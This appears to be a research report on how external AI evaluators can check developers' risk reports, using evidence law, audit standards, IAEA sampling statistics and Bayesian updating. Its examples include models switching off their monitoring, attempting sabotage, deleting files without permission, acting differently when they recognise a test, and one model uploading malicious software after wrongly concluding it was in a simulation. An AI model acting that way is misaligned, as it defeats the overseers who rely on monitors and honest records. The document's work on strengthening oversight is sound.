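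The best argument against treating a developer's report like a judge's finding is that deference could let consistent bias through. Suppose a risk report depends on ten choices, each between two reasonable views of the evidence that would both survive clear-error review. If a neutral author's choices were like independent coin tosses, all ten would favour the developer in about one report in 1,024. An author who wants to release the model could make all ten in the developer's favour, and a reviewer who deferred on each one would approve the whole report.

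At a trial, the opposing lawyers look for those choices and attack them before the judge decides. A developer can ask some of its staff to attack a draft, which helps, but they answer to the same managers as the people who wrote it. An appeal court also has all the evidence, which both sides helped to assemble, while an evaluator mostly sees what the developer chose to record and share. The evaluator may be unable to apply the clear-error test, because the document that would convince it of a mistake could be among those it never received.

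Overall, a developer's report is more like a statement from a well-placed witness who is also a party to the case. It most resembles a judge's finding on narrow technical facts, such as why a tool failed, and least resembles one on a conclusion like "the risk is low", which depends on many choices.

### Findings that one side wrote

Courts sometimes issue findings that an interested party drafted, as the trial judge in Anderson did. After two days of evidence, the judge announced in a short memorandum that Phyllis Anderson had won, and asked her lawyers to write more detailed findings. They sent a long draft, the city's lawyers filed detailed objections, and her lawyers replied. The judge then issued the final version. The Fourth Circuit, which had often condemned this practice, thought the practice justified a closer look at the record.

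The U.S. Supreme Court shared some of the unease. It had criticised judges for copying a winner's draft word for word, particularly when the draft stated conclusions without citing the evidence, and it recognised that lawyers who know they have won may exaggerate. Even so, it held that copied findings are still the court's own, and that an appeal court may reverse them only for clear error. It was less concerned in Anderson's case because the judge had set the framework, the city had answered at length, and the final findings differed considerably from the draft.

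An evaluator does something similar when its review adopts parts of a developer's risk report. The rule that adopted findings become the court's own establishes who is responsible for them, not whether they are true. To help judge whether they are true, a reader can look for the details that reassured the justices by checking whether the evaluator formed its main conclusions before reading the developer's, whether it cites evidence it saw for itself, and how far its text departs from the developer's draft. In a typical review, the developer writes first and the evaluator responds, so the developer sets the framework. Usually nobody challenges the developer's draft as the city's lawyers challenged the proposed findings.

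### How courts treat observers with a stake

The Federal Rules of Evidence determine what a US federal court may consider at trial. Several of them address a problem that evaluators also face, which is that someone else knows more about the facts and may want a particular answer.

Rule 602 lets ordinary witnesses testify only about what they know personally. Somebody who wasn't there can only pass on another person's account, and can't answer questions about what that person might have missed. If a company's head of policy tells an evaluator that the model never tried to switch off its monitoring during training, the evaluator should find out which engineers watched the training runs and speak to them.

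A statement made outside court is hearsay if a party offers it to prove what it asserts. Courts exclude hearsay unless an exception applies, because the speaker wasn't under oath and can't be questioned by the other side. Jesse Furman, a federal judge, chairs the committee that proposes changes to these rules. Furman (2026) states in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that "the solution to hearsay is cross-examination". If an engineer tells an evaluator that the red team (the staff who attack a model to find its weaknesses) found nothing serious, the evaluator should interview the red team. A published risk report has the same weakness until someone who did the work answers questions about it.

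Rule 801(d)(2) makes an exception for a party's own statements, but only when the opposing side offers them. It covers what employees say about matters within their jobs while they work there. Its drafters relied on fairness rather than reliability, since a company can't reasonably complain that it had no chance to cross-examine itself, and it can explain what it meant. If a monitoring engineer messages a colleague that the monitor misses half of the model's bad actions, an opponent could use that message against the company, but the company couldn't use this rule to offer a message praising the monitor as proof that it works. Damaging admissions also tend to be more believable than boasts, but the rule doesn't depend on that, since it covers statements that seemed harmless when made.

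Rule 803(6) admits a business record if someone with knowledge supplied the information at about the time of the event and the business regularly makes such records. A judge will still exclude the record if the opponent shows that its source or method of preparation makes it untrustworthy. Judge Learned Hand, in a passage the U.S. Supreme Court quoted in 1943, explained that people accept a large business's records "upon the faith of the routine itself" because each transaction passes through many hands and nobody remembers the whole of it. A developer's daily count of blocked requests is a good example if its operations staff use the count to run the service, because they would soon notice an error.

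Rule 1002 requires the original document when a party wants to prove what a document says, although an accurate copy will usually do. Exact wording can decide a case, and people often misremember it. If a developer reports that it told the model to stay inside the test environment, the evaluator should ask for the instructions themselves. If the model found an outside connection, its behavior would look very different depending on whether the instructions banned such connections or said that none existed.

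Under Rule 1006 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party may use a summary to prove the content of records too numerous to examine conveniently in court, but must let the other parties examine or copy the records. An amendment in December 2024 made clear that the summary is itself evidence, whether or not the underlying records are. The access requirement matters because a party is less likely to distort a summary that its opponent can check. Anthropic's count of three incidents in 141,006 test runs is the kind of summary the rule covers. An opponent in court would be entitled to see the runs, whereas an evaluator without that access has to trust the company's count.

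### The engineer's statement in Palmer v. Hoffman

On the night of 25 December 1940, an accident at a railway crossing in Massachusetts injured a man named Hoffman and killed his wife. Hoffman sued the railway. The jury had to decide whether the crew had failed to ring a bell, blow a whistle or keep a light burning on the front of the train.

Two days after the accident, the train's engineer signed a statement at the railway's freight office, after an interview with an assistant superintendent of the railway and a representative of the state's utilities commission. According to the Second Circuit's opinion in *Hoffman v. Palmer* (1942), two other railway employees were present and the state's representative took only a minor part. The engineer died before the trial, so the railway offered his statement under a 1936 law on business records, which preceded Rule 803(6), and offered to prove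 that it took such statements regularly. The trial judge excluded the statement, and the jury awarded Hoffman about $25,000 for himself and $9,000 for his wife's estate.

The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the exclusion in Palmer v. Hoffman (1943). The railway needed payrolls and bills of lading (receipts for cargo) to run trains, but the justices wrote that the "primary utility" of accident statements was "in litigating, not in railroading." If a record only had to be made routinely to be trusted, any company could turn its own version of an accident into a trusted record by setting up a system for writing such versions down.

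A developer's public incident report resembles the engineer's statement, because the company writes it after the event, knowing that regulators, customers and perhaps courts will read it. Publishing a report after every incident doesn't solve this problem. The railway argued that it took such statements regularly, and that argument failed. Having an outsider at the interviews doesn't solve it either if the outsider does as little as the man from the utilities commission did.

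An internal engineering review is harder to classify. Engineers write it to prevent another failure, which is part of running the system. But the justices excluded the engineer's statement even though they accepted that an accident report can also give managers information to act on. An evaluator should probably trust such a review more than a press release and less than the records it is based on.

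Automatic logs are more like bills of lading. A developer needs them to charge customers and find faults, and software writes each entry before anyone knows there will be a dispute. In Hoffman's case, a device that recorded every use of the whistle would have been better evidence of whether it blew than the engineer's account. US courts generally don't treat purely automatic output as hearsay, because no person has made a statement. They ask instead whether the output is authentic, which a party can show under Rule 901(b)(9) by describing the process and showing that it produces accurate results. A Texas Law Review essay, *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, discusses the criticism that this rule confuses authenticity with reliability. The distinction matters for evaluators too, since a network log can be the genuine output of a developer's software and still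 omit half the connections.

The reasoning in Palmer has limits. The appeal court had relied heavily on the engineer's motive to protect himself and the railway. Judge Charles Clark objected in dissent that a test of motive would exclude nearly every grocer's account book. The drafters of Rule 803(6) later gave up on a precise test and told judges to consider trustworthiness as a whole.

Courts have also been more willing to admit some accident reports. A Michigan Law Review note, *Evidence-Hearsay-Admissibility of Accident Reports Under the Federal Business Records Act*, describes a case in which a seaman slipped on a walkway. The trial judge excluded a report by the seaman's superior that was required for his compensation claim, and the appeal court ordered a new trial. Two of the appeal judges followed different lines of reasoning, so the case doesn't establish a clear rule about compulsory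 reports. A simple way for an evaluator to apply Palmer is to ask what the developer used a record for before anything went wrong.

### Documents against memory

Another problem with interviews is that honest people misremember. The best-known English statement of this is in *Gestmin SGPS Sa v Credit Suisse (UK) Ltd and Another* (2013), in which a Portuguese investment company sued a bank over investments that had lost money. The witnesses had to recall conversations from years earlier. Under the heading *Evidence based on recollection* (Leggatt, 2013), the judge wrote that the legal system had not absorbed a century of psychological research on memory. Neither the vividness of a memory nor the confidence of a witness is a safe guide to accuracy, though people assume that both are.

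*Gestmin SGPS Sa v Credit Suisse (UK) Ltd and Another* also describes how a lawsuit can reshape a witness's memory. A written statement may go through several drafts, and months later the witness rereads it along with other documents before giving evidence. By then the witness increasingly remembers the statement instead of the event, whether or not the statement is true. Leggatt concluded that a judge in a commercial case should rely little, if at all, on what witnesses recall of conversations, and should work from documents and known or probable facts. He still thought cross-examination was useful, mainly for testing the documents and learning about the people who wrote them.

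Some judges then treated this advice almost as a rule, and the Court of Appeal corrected them in Kogan v Martin (2019), where a former couple disagreed about who had written the screenplay of *Florence Foster Jenkins*. The court held that Gestmin had not laid down a general principle, and that a judge who knows memory is fallible must still make findings on all the evidence, including the testimony. It ordered a new trial. Leggatt had been writing about commercial cases, in which people put most things on paper, while two people who live together and talk about a script may leave few documents.

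Work inside an AI company falls somewhere between the two. Chat messages and records of code changes preserve a great deal, but managers may decide to accept a worrying test result at a meeting without minutes. Only the people who attended can then explain why. An evaluator should interview them early, preferably before they have read the company's draft report, and compare their answers with messages from the time. Staff may also write less candidly once they know that outsiders will read their messages.

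### Proposed Rule 707 and evidence from AI systems

A developer may have an AI model read a hundred thousand transcripts and write the summary. US courts have a similar problem with conclusions that software produces. Under Rule 702, a human expert's opinion must help the court, use sufficient facts and apply reliable methods reliably. But a party might offer a program's conclusion through a witness who, as Furman puts it, merely "pressed the button". National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* gives the example of an AI diagnostic report offered in a malpractice case to show that a doctor missed a diagnosis. Proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's standards to such output when no expert presents it.

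The proposal is not in force, and its prospects have worsened. Furman's committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish it for comment, and only the Justice Department voted against. The department later predicted "profound and non-salutary impacts on litigation", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. An association of trial lawyers feared that the rule would apply to ordinary location data and surveillance footage, and other critics worried about the cost of experts. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

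In May 2026 the committee declined to recommend the rule and redrafted it. The new draft covers "artificial intelligence" instead of "machine-generated" evidence. It ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result, and it requires advance notice to the other side. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that month that no version could take effect for more than three years. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that invited experts at an October hearing in Boston struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. By early November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026).

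Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) summarises another solution, proposed by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin. He would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI systems, so that a witness could not repeat a chatbot's conclusion, just as they could not repeat a neighbour's, unless an exception applied. Furman's committee thought the hearsay rule was a poor fit because nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

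An evaluator is better placed than a court to test a developer's method. If a developer used an AI model to search its transcripts for break-ins, the evaluator can give the same model transcripts with known break-ins and count how many it finds. That checks whether the method is reliable, which is what the draft of Rule 707 would require.

Bellin's approach is useful for a different part of the evidence, the model's written account of its own situation. In the run where Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software, the log recorded the upload automatically, but the model's mistaken conclusion that it was inside a simulation was more like a statement from someone who is not in court.

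### Where courtroom rules fit badly

Courts usually decide what happened, while evaluators mostly estimate what a system might do. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in Anderson that a trial judge can often determine only whether the plaintiff's account is "more likely to be true than not". Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model would sabotage the work of the company using it. A court applying that standard would find the danger unproven. An evaluator who reported only that conclusion would leave out the 20% estimate, which is the most important number in its assessment.

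The rules also determine whether a jury may consider a piece of evidence at all. Furman describes a proposed amendment to make explicit that the party offering evidence must show that it is more likely than not admissible. An evaluator has no jury to protect and little reason to discard anything. Second-hand gossip about a failed test would be weak evidence in a report, but it might lead to a log that shows whether the test failed. The 1936 law in Palmer is a better model for evaluators. Once a record met the law's basic conditions, a defect such as its author's lack of personal knowledge affected the record's weight but not its admissibility.

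Some rules exclude evidence for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. From 1910, US railways had to report accidents monthly, under oath, to a federal commission. The same law barred anyone from using those reports in a suit for damages, presumably so that railways would report frankly. An evaluator who isn't bringing a lawsuit should read such reports closely. But if the findings might later help somebody sue the developer, its staff have reason to write and speak more guardedly.

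A judge works mainly with the evidence that the parties bring, and has to decide the case even if that evidence is thin. An evaluator has large advantages here, because it can ask for another log, run a test or return in a month, and it can report that it doesn't know. But many courtroom safeguards work only because an opponent has the time and motive to use them. Access to the records behind a summary, for example, helps only if somebody reads them. An evaluator has to search for flaws as an opposing lawyer would and then judge fairly how much they matter, often with a small staff and a deadline that the developer has set.

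## How do auditors and nuclear inspectors check what they are told?

Financial auditors and nuclear inspectors also start from an account written by the party they are checking. A company prepares its own financial statements, and the operator of a nuclear plant declares how much uranium or plutonium it holds. Neither profession has an opposing lawyer to find the errors in that account, so each has written rules for finding them. The auditors' rules mostly concern which evidence to trust, while the inspectors' rules are largely statistical.

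### Which evidence auditors trust most

Auditors in many countries follow International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 500. In the United States, auditors of listed companies follow a similar standard, *AS 1105*, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the ISAs, proposed a replacement for ISA 500 in August 2026. The IAASB's *Latest On Our Projects* (2026) lists the draft as open for comment until December, so ISA 500 still applies.

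Both standards rank evidence by where it comes from and how the auditor got it. Suppose a company claims to have £2 million in the bank. The best evidence is a letter that the bank sends straight to the auditor, because the bank is independent of the company and knows the balance. The company's own ledger is weaker. It carries more weight if the company has good internal controls, which are routines that prevent or catch mistakes, such as a second person checking every entry. An original bank statement is better than a scan, which somebody could have altered. The finance director's word is weaker still. The FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 500* (2025), the British edition of ISA 500, ranks notes written during a meeting above a later spoken account of it.

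Auditors also prefer evidence they obtain directly. An auditor learns more by watching a company apply a control than by asking whether the company applies it.

These are rules of thumb, and the FRC warns that they have important exceptions. An outside source that doesn't know the facts is unreliable however independent it is, which is presumably why the preferred source in the American version is both independent and knowledgeable. Irregular, for example, didn't know that its test environment for Anthropic was open to the internet. If an evaluator had written to Irregular in May 2026 to check that the machines had no internet access, Irregular would probably have confirmed it in good faith.

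Auditors need more evidence when the risk of a serious error is higher. But under the PCAOB standard, more evidence of the same type can't make up for that evidence's poor quality. By that rule, twenty interviews with a developer's staff can't replace the developer's logs, particularly if all twenty learned what happened from the same memo.

Much of what an auditor reads comes from the company being audited. Before relying on it, an American auditor has to test whether it is accurate and complete, or test the company's controls for keeping it accurate and complete. For fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, the PCAOB (2025) has extended this requirement to electronic information that the company received from somebody else and passed on. The auditor has to find out where the information came from and how the company handled it, and then test whether the company changed it or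 test the controls over it. An evaluator has the same problem when a developer forwards an outside tester's results, though the evaluator can often ask the tester for a copy.

Completeness is harder to test than accuracy. In the FRC's example of a company's unpaid bills, an auditor may find debts the company doesn't owe by checking the items on its list. To find debts the company left out, the auditor has to look at later payments, unpaid invoices and suppliers' statements. Likewise, an evaluator can't find incidents missing from a developer's list by reading the list, and needs records made for another purpose, such as network traffic or complaints from outside.

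### Asking, watching and repeating the work

Auditors ask a lot of questions. According to the FRC, the answers may uncover a misstatement, but they ordinarily aren't enough by themselves to show that there is none or that a control works. Similarly, an evaluator learns something important if an engineer admits that a safety monitor failed last month, but still has to test the monitor if the engineer says it works.

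Watching is better, but it has limits. Both standards warn that an observation covers only the moment it is made, and that people may work differently when watched. Warehouse staff will probably count more carefully with the auditor standing next to them. AI models have a version of this problem called evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is being tested and may change its behaviour.

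Auditors can also repeat a company's procedure themselves, which they call reperformance. Suppose a clerk compares the company's cash records with its bank statement every month and signs a form to confirm that they match. An auditor could inspect the forms, but a signature doesn't prove that the clerk made the comparison. To reperform the check, the auditor independently compares the records and the statement for a given month, such as March. Recalculation is a smaller job because it checks only the arithmetic.

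An evaluator can use both recalculation and reperformance. If a developer reports that a model attempted sabotage in 60 of 2,000 test runs, or 3%, recalculation means dividing 60 by 2,000. To reperform the work, the evaluator would apply the developer's grading rules to the same transcripts and count again, and might find 110 attempts. However, reperformance does not check the inputs. If the developer's software failed to save the worst transcripts, the evaluator and the developer would agree on a count that was too low.

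### Why auditors want it in writing

Towards the end of an audit, managers sign a letter to the auditor confirming, among other things, that they have handed over all the relevant information. ISA 580 calls such statements written representations. The equivalent in AI evaluation is an attestation. The IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 580* (2022), the Irish edition, treats written representations as necessary evidence, but not as sufficient on their own for anything they cover. An older edition published by the FRC says that a reliable letter doesn't change how much other evidence the auditor must gather.

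Auditors insist on a written statement from managers, even though it carries little weight, because some facts are known only to the managers, such as whether they have held anything back. The ICAI's *SA 580*, a set of slides on the Indian edition, gives two more reasons. Managers may think harder about a statement when they have to put it in writing, and if they refuse or change the wording, this may alert the auditor to a serious problem. The British edition of ISA 500 counts a refusal as evidence in itself.

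An evaluator should therefore ask for an attestation even if it wouldn't rely on one. A developer that has handed over every transcript from a test can easily sign a statement saying so. If the developer's lawyers change "every transcript" to "every relevant transcript", the evaluator should ask who decided what was relevant.

Statements of intent are harder to check, because there may be little evidence besides the managers' word. The FRC suggests looking at whether managers have done what they said in the past, what reasons they give for their current plan, and whether they are able to carry it out. Those would be good questions to ask about a developer's promise to pause training if a model becomes too dangerous.

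### Wirecard's missing €1.9 billion

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its cash probably didn't exist. A trustee supposedly held the money in bank accounts in the Philippines. Wirecard's auditor, EY, had approved its financial statements for years.

In earlier years the money was supposedly at OCBC, a bank in Singapore. The Financial Times reported in 2020 that EY hadn't asked OCBC directly about the money between 2016 and 2018, and had relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard. OCBC would have held the cash. The trustee worked for Wirecard, though its letters look like independent evidence because a trustee is outside the company.

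In April 2020 KPMG, another audit firm, reported after a special investigation that it couldn't verify a large part of Wirecard's revenue. EY then sought confirmation from the two Philippine banks named in the paperwork. Both replied that the documents were false and that Wirecard wasn't a customer. Martin Wambach, the special investigator for the German parliament's inquiry, concluded in 2021 that EY had missed signs of fraud and accepted executives' spoken assurances on key questions. EY maintained that it was the victim of an elaborate fraud.

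The current rules already rank a bank's direct answer above second-hand documents, so EY didn't need a better ranking to avoid the mistake. The proposed ISA 500 would be somewhat stricter. *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a consultation paper from the Australian standard-setter, the AUASB, explains that auditors would have to evaluate the reliability of information instead of merely considering its reliability. Depending on the case, they would look at accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility. The IAASB also wants to drop a passage in another standard about accepting documents as genuine, although auditors still wouldn't have to authenticate every document. The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) sets the end of 2027 as the target for a final text.

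Evaluators can apply the lesson more simply by asking whoever holds the record. If a developer claims that its model contacted no outside servers during a test, the cloud company that carried the traffic is a better source than a contractor the developer hired to run the test.

### How many containers does an inspector have to measure?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. The operator of a plant declares what each container holds, and inspectors measure some of the containers. Under the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard, an auditor may pick items because they are large or look suspicious, but can't apply the results to the items left unchecked. An inspector likewise needs a random sample to draw conclusions about all the containers.

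*Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute* (Krieger and Burr) describes how the IAEA decides on its sample size. The agency supposes that enough items are defective to provide a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly the amount needed for one bomb (8 kg for plutonium), and calculates how likely the inspector is to pick at least one of them.

Suppose that d of N items are false and an inspector draws n at random. Any particular false item has a probability of 1 − n/N of staying out of the sample, so all d of them stay out with a probability of roughly (1 − n/N)^d. The inspector sets this equal to β, the highest acceptable probability of missing them all, and solves for n:

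n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

Suppose a developer has falsified 10 of 1,000 transcripts and β is 0.05. The tenth root of 0.05 is about 0.741, so n is 1,000 × (1 − 0.741), or about 259 transcripts. The exact calculation, which accounts for how each draw changes the remaining pool, gives 258.

The number of transcripts an evaluator needs to read depends heavily on how many are false. If 100 were falsified, it would need to read only 30 transcripts, but if just one were, it would need to read 950. By the same formula, an evaluator would have needed to read about 55,000 transcripts to catch one of the six break-ins among Anthropic's 141,006 runs.

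Inspectors must therefore consider how an operator might cheat. Suppose a store has 100 containers with 2 kg of plutonium in each, and the operator wants 8 kg. It could empty four containers, take half the contents of eight, or take 0.1 kg from each of eighty. With β at 0.05, the formula gives sample sizes of 53, 32 and 4 containers. Almost any instrument can detect an empty container, but detecting a 5% loss takes a very precise one, so inspectors make many quick measurements and a few precise ones.

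The IAEA's plans assume that all containers in a group hold the same amount. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* examines what happens if they don't and the operator takes what it needs from as few containers as possible. If two of the 100 containers held 4 kg each, the operator could empty just those two, and inspectors would have to sample 78 containers instead of 53. Transcripts vary far more than containers do. A developer that wanted to hide one serious incident might need to alter only one transcript, and random sampling is a poor way to find that transcript.

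The formula also assumes that the inspector recognises every false item they examine. If an evaluator notices a falsified transcript only half the time, it has to read twice as many, or about 518 of the 1,000. If it notices only one in five of the falsified transcripts it reads, it has about an 11% chance of missing all ten even after reading all 1,000.

### When every difference is small

An operator that takes a little material from each of many containers may leave no single discrepancy large enough to prove anything, since two measurements of the same container will differ slightly even when both are made honestly. In its manual on the statistics of inspection, the IAEA (1982) distinguishes errors, which are differences between the measured value and the true value, from mistakes, in which the reported value isn't the one that was measured.

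Inspectors first subtract their own value from the operator's for each container in the sample and test each difference. They then look for a pattern across the containers with a figure called D, which Burr (2016) explains in *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty in IAEA safeguards*. D is the average difference multiplied by the number of containers in the store. It estimates how much the operator has overstated the store's total.

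Suppose the store has 50 items and the inspector measures 10. The operator's values for those 10 are on average 0.05 kg higher than the inspector's, so D is 50 × 0.05, or 2.5 kg. The differences vary with a standard deviation of 0.1 kg. The standard error of their average is 0.1 divided by the square root of 10, or about 0.032 kg, and multiplying by 50 gives a standard error for D of about 1.6 kg.

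The store therefore appears to be 2.5 kg short, but the estimate is only about 1.6 standard errors from zero. If the operator were honest, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, more than a tenth of the time. The inspector can't fairly accuse the operator on this evidence, but shouldn't report that everything is in order either. The inspector should measure more items next.

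More measurements won't correct a systematic error, however. If the inspector's scale reads 0.05 kg too low every time, D will come out at about 2.5 kg even though nothing is missing, and weighing all 50 items will only make the result look more certain. Burr includes both random and systematic errors in the calculation and estimates their size from earlier inspections. An evaluator's harness can also cause a systematic error. If its tools are worse than the developer's, the model will solve fewer tasks for the evaluator, and the developer will appear to have exaggerated.

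Comparing two measurements of the same container also prevents differences between containers from affecting the result. If the operator had declared only a total, the inspector would have to estimate it from the ten weights alone. If the contents typically varied by 1 kg, the standard error would be around 15 kg instead of 1.6 kg. For the same reason, a developer's test results are much easier to check if the developer reports the result for every task rather than only an average. An evaluator can then rerun a few of the tasks and compare the results one by one.

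Operators also have to account for material over time. The opening stock plus deliveries, minus whatever has left, should equal the closing stock, and inspectors call any gap "material unaccounted for". An operator that has secretly removed 2 kg could close the gap by overstating what remains, so inspectors need their own measurements to check the operator's figures.

### Can an evaluator check an AI model in the same way?

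A model's behaviour depends on its instructions, its tools and perhaps on whether it recognises a test, whereas plutonium weighs the same whether or not an inspector is present. Suppose a developer reports that its model deletes files without permission in 2% of sessions. If an evaluator using different tools finds 6%, the developer's figure may still be correct. Even if the evaluator also finds 2%, the rate may be different when customers connect the model to their own software.

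Transcripts are more like containers, because they don't change once a run is finished. The sampling formula applies directly to a set of 1,000 stored transcripts, as long as the developer hands over or locks the whole set before it learns which ones the evaluator will read. A good result would show that the records are probably accurate, but not how the model will behave in future. An evaluator that runs the model 259 times and never sees it delete a file can be 95% confident that the deletion rate is below about 1.2%, but only for runs under the same conditions.

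Findings about an AI system also go out of date faster. Nuclear inspectors can put seals on a store and leave cameras running, so much of what they found still holds when they return. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks, because the developer keeps changing the model and the software around it. They want each finding to come with the conditions it depends on, and to lapse automatically when those no longer hold. Financial auditors mostly avoid this problem because they give an opinion on a year that has already ended.

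A missing transcript is also harder to notice than missing nuclear material. Nuclear material doesn't disappear, so a stolen container leaves a gap in the accounts unless somebody falsifies them. Deleting a transcript leaves a gap only if the run was also recorded elsewhere. Developers do have other records, such as billing records for computing time, and an evaluator could compare these with the transcripts it received. The comparison would be rough, because runs vary in length, but it might reveal that a whole batch was missing.

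The auditors' ranking of evidence is easier to apply to AI, because it mostly concerns how people report things. Brundage and colleagues' proposed assurance levels for AI audits also depend partly on how little the auditor relies on the company's statements. The preference for direct evidence needs the most care. It works well for counting stock, which is hard to get badly wrong, but an evaluator's test of a model can fail because the harness is poor or the model detects the test. In those cases, the developer's logs of ordinary use may be the better evidence.

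## How much should a developer's report change an evaluator's estimate?

A developer's report that its model is safe is good evidence only if the developer would have been less likely to publish the same report about a dangerous model. If the developer would have published it either way, the report shouldn't change an evaluator's estimate. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) calls such evidence neutral news.

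An evaluator can use Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, to calculate how much a developer's report should change its estimate. It needs its estimate from before it read the report, the probability that a developer with a dangerous model would send such a report, and the probability that a developer with a safe model would send one.

### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model sometimes switches off the software that monitors it, and puts the chance at 20% based on experience with similar models. The developer then reports that it looked for this behaviour and found none. If the model doesn't have the behaviour, the developer would nearly always report this, say with a probability of 0.95, and would otherwise raise a false alarm. But the developer might give the same report even if the model does have the behaviour, say with a probability of 0.6, because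 it tested badly or left out what it found. These numbers, like the others in this section, are illustrative.

In 1,000 such cases, the model would have the behaviour in 200, and 120 of those 200 developers would still give a clean report. In the other 800 cases, where the model doesn't have the behaviour, 760 developers would give a clean report. The model would therefore have the behaviour in 120 of the 880 cases with clean reports, so a clean report lowers the estimate only from 20% to about 14%.

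The remaining developers, 80 of the 200 and 40 of the 800, report that they found the behaviour. The model has the behaviour in 80 of these 120 cases, so a report of the behaviour raises the estimate from 20% to about 67%.

The calculation is quicker with odds. The evaluator multiplies its starting odds by the likelihood ratio, which here is how many times more probable the report is with the behaviour than without it:

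odds after the report = odds before × P(report, if the behaviour exists) ÷ P(report, if it doesn't)

A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio for a report of the behaviour is 0.4 ÷ 0.05, or 8, so the odds become 8 to 4. For the clean report, the ratio is about 0.63, so the odds become 0.63 to 4.

Evaluators with different starting estimates can use the same ratios. One who started at 50% would end at about 39% after the clean report and 89% after the other. The evaluators would still disagree about the risk, but they would agree on which report was more reassuring and how strong each was as evidence.

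### Why bad news deserves more weight

The same developer's bad news moved the estimate much further than its good news. A developer usually wants to release its model, so it has little reason to invent a flaw and some reason to overlook one. (US courts also let an opponent use a company's own statements against it, though on grounds of fairness.)

A clean report can be weak evidence even from an honest developer, because its tests may miss the behaviour. Suppose the tests catch the behaviour 60% of the time when it exists, and the developer reports two-thirds of what they catch. When the behaviour exists, the developer then reports it 40% of the time and gives a clean report 60% of the time, as in the example. A clean report would lower the estimate to about 10% if the developer reported everything its tests caught, or if it still reported only two-thirds but its tests caught 90%. A developer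 that had never looked for the behaviour could truthfully say it had found nothing, but that statement should barely change the estimate.

Before opening the report, the evaluator sees an 88% chance that it will be clean and a 12% chance that it will report the behaviour. The average of the estimates it would reach in each case, weighted by those probabilities, must equal its original 20%. A clean report therefore can't lower the estimate much if the evaluator was almost sure to get one, but it should lower it at least slightly if a report of the behaviour would have raised it.

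In some cases bad news deserves less weight, because a company may want investors or customers to think its model is alarmingly powerful. If developers falsely reported the behaviour in 20% of cases instead of 5%, a report would raise the estimate only to 33%. So an evaluator should ask what the developer stands to gain from each possible report.

Bad news is also easier to prove than good news. If the developer shares the transcript of the model switching off its monitor, a false alarm becomes very unlikely and the evaluator's estimate rises towards certainty.

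### When the evaluator's own test is also clean

Suppose the evaluator now runs a direct test, which also finds nothing. Assume the test comes out clean for 98% of models without the behaviour and 30% of models with it. Of the 120 models that have the behaviour despite a clean report, 36 would pass the test, as would about 745 of the 760 without it. The estimate falls to 36 in 781, or about 5%. Most of the drop comes from the test, which would have lowered the estimate from 20% to about 7% even without the developer's report.

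The 5% figure is correct only if the test's mistakes are independent of the developer's, and they may well not be. The evaluator might have borrowed the developer's prompts or harness, or the model might recognise both tests and behave well in both. Suppose that, as a result, the evaluator's test misses the behaviour in 80% of the models where the developer's test also missed it. Then 96 of the 120 models would pass, and the second clean result would lower the estimate only to about 11%.

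An evaluator who raises the 0.3 to 0.8 must also accept that its test is worse than it thought. Developers give clean reports in 60% of the cases where the behaviour exists. A test that misses 80% of those cases misses at least 48% of all cases where the behaviour exists, so its overall miss rate can't be 30%. If the evaluator measured the 30% on a fair cross-section of models with the behaviour, overlap could raise the 0.3 to 0.5 at most, and the estimate would be about 7%. The 11% estimate applies if the evaluator measured its test on easier cases, such as flaws it had planted itself.

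An evaluator who reuses a developer's test shares its blind spots, so the test is a poor check on a developer that used it and honestly missed something. It can still be a decent check on a developer that found a behaviour and left it out of the report, because the omission doesn't make the test more likely to miss the behaviour.

### When the developer leaves a result out

A report may also omit a result the evaluator expected. The economists Paul Milgrom and Sanford Grossman argued in 1981 that a buyer should assume the worst about anything a seller withholds. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller of apples in closed boxes who may keep quiet but may not lie. If the seller says a box holds at least six apples, a buyer can conclude that it holds exactly six, because with seven the seller would have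 said "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should expect an empty box.

Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* illustrates the argument step by step with students' grades. To apply it to AI, suppose many developers score their monitoring software from 0 to 100, every score is equally likely, and at first only developers with scores above 90 publish them. The silent ones then average 45, so evaluators assume 45 for each of them. Any developer with a score between 45 and 90 now looks worse than it is, so it gains by publishing. Once those developers have published, the silent ones average 22.5, and everyone above that has a reason to publish too. This continues until only a developer with a score of zero has nothing to gain from publishing.

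This works only if developers cannot lie, evaluators can check what developers publish without spending time or money, and evaluators know that the developer has a score. Milgrom's version also assumes that the buyer can verify the seller's statement "I have reported everything I know," but evaluators can rarely verify this statement from a developer.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, offered two theories of why managers withhold information even when disclosing it wouldn't help a competitor. In the better-known one, which Smith describes, managers may have no information to disclose and can't prove that they have none, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one with no news.

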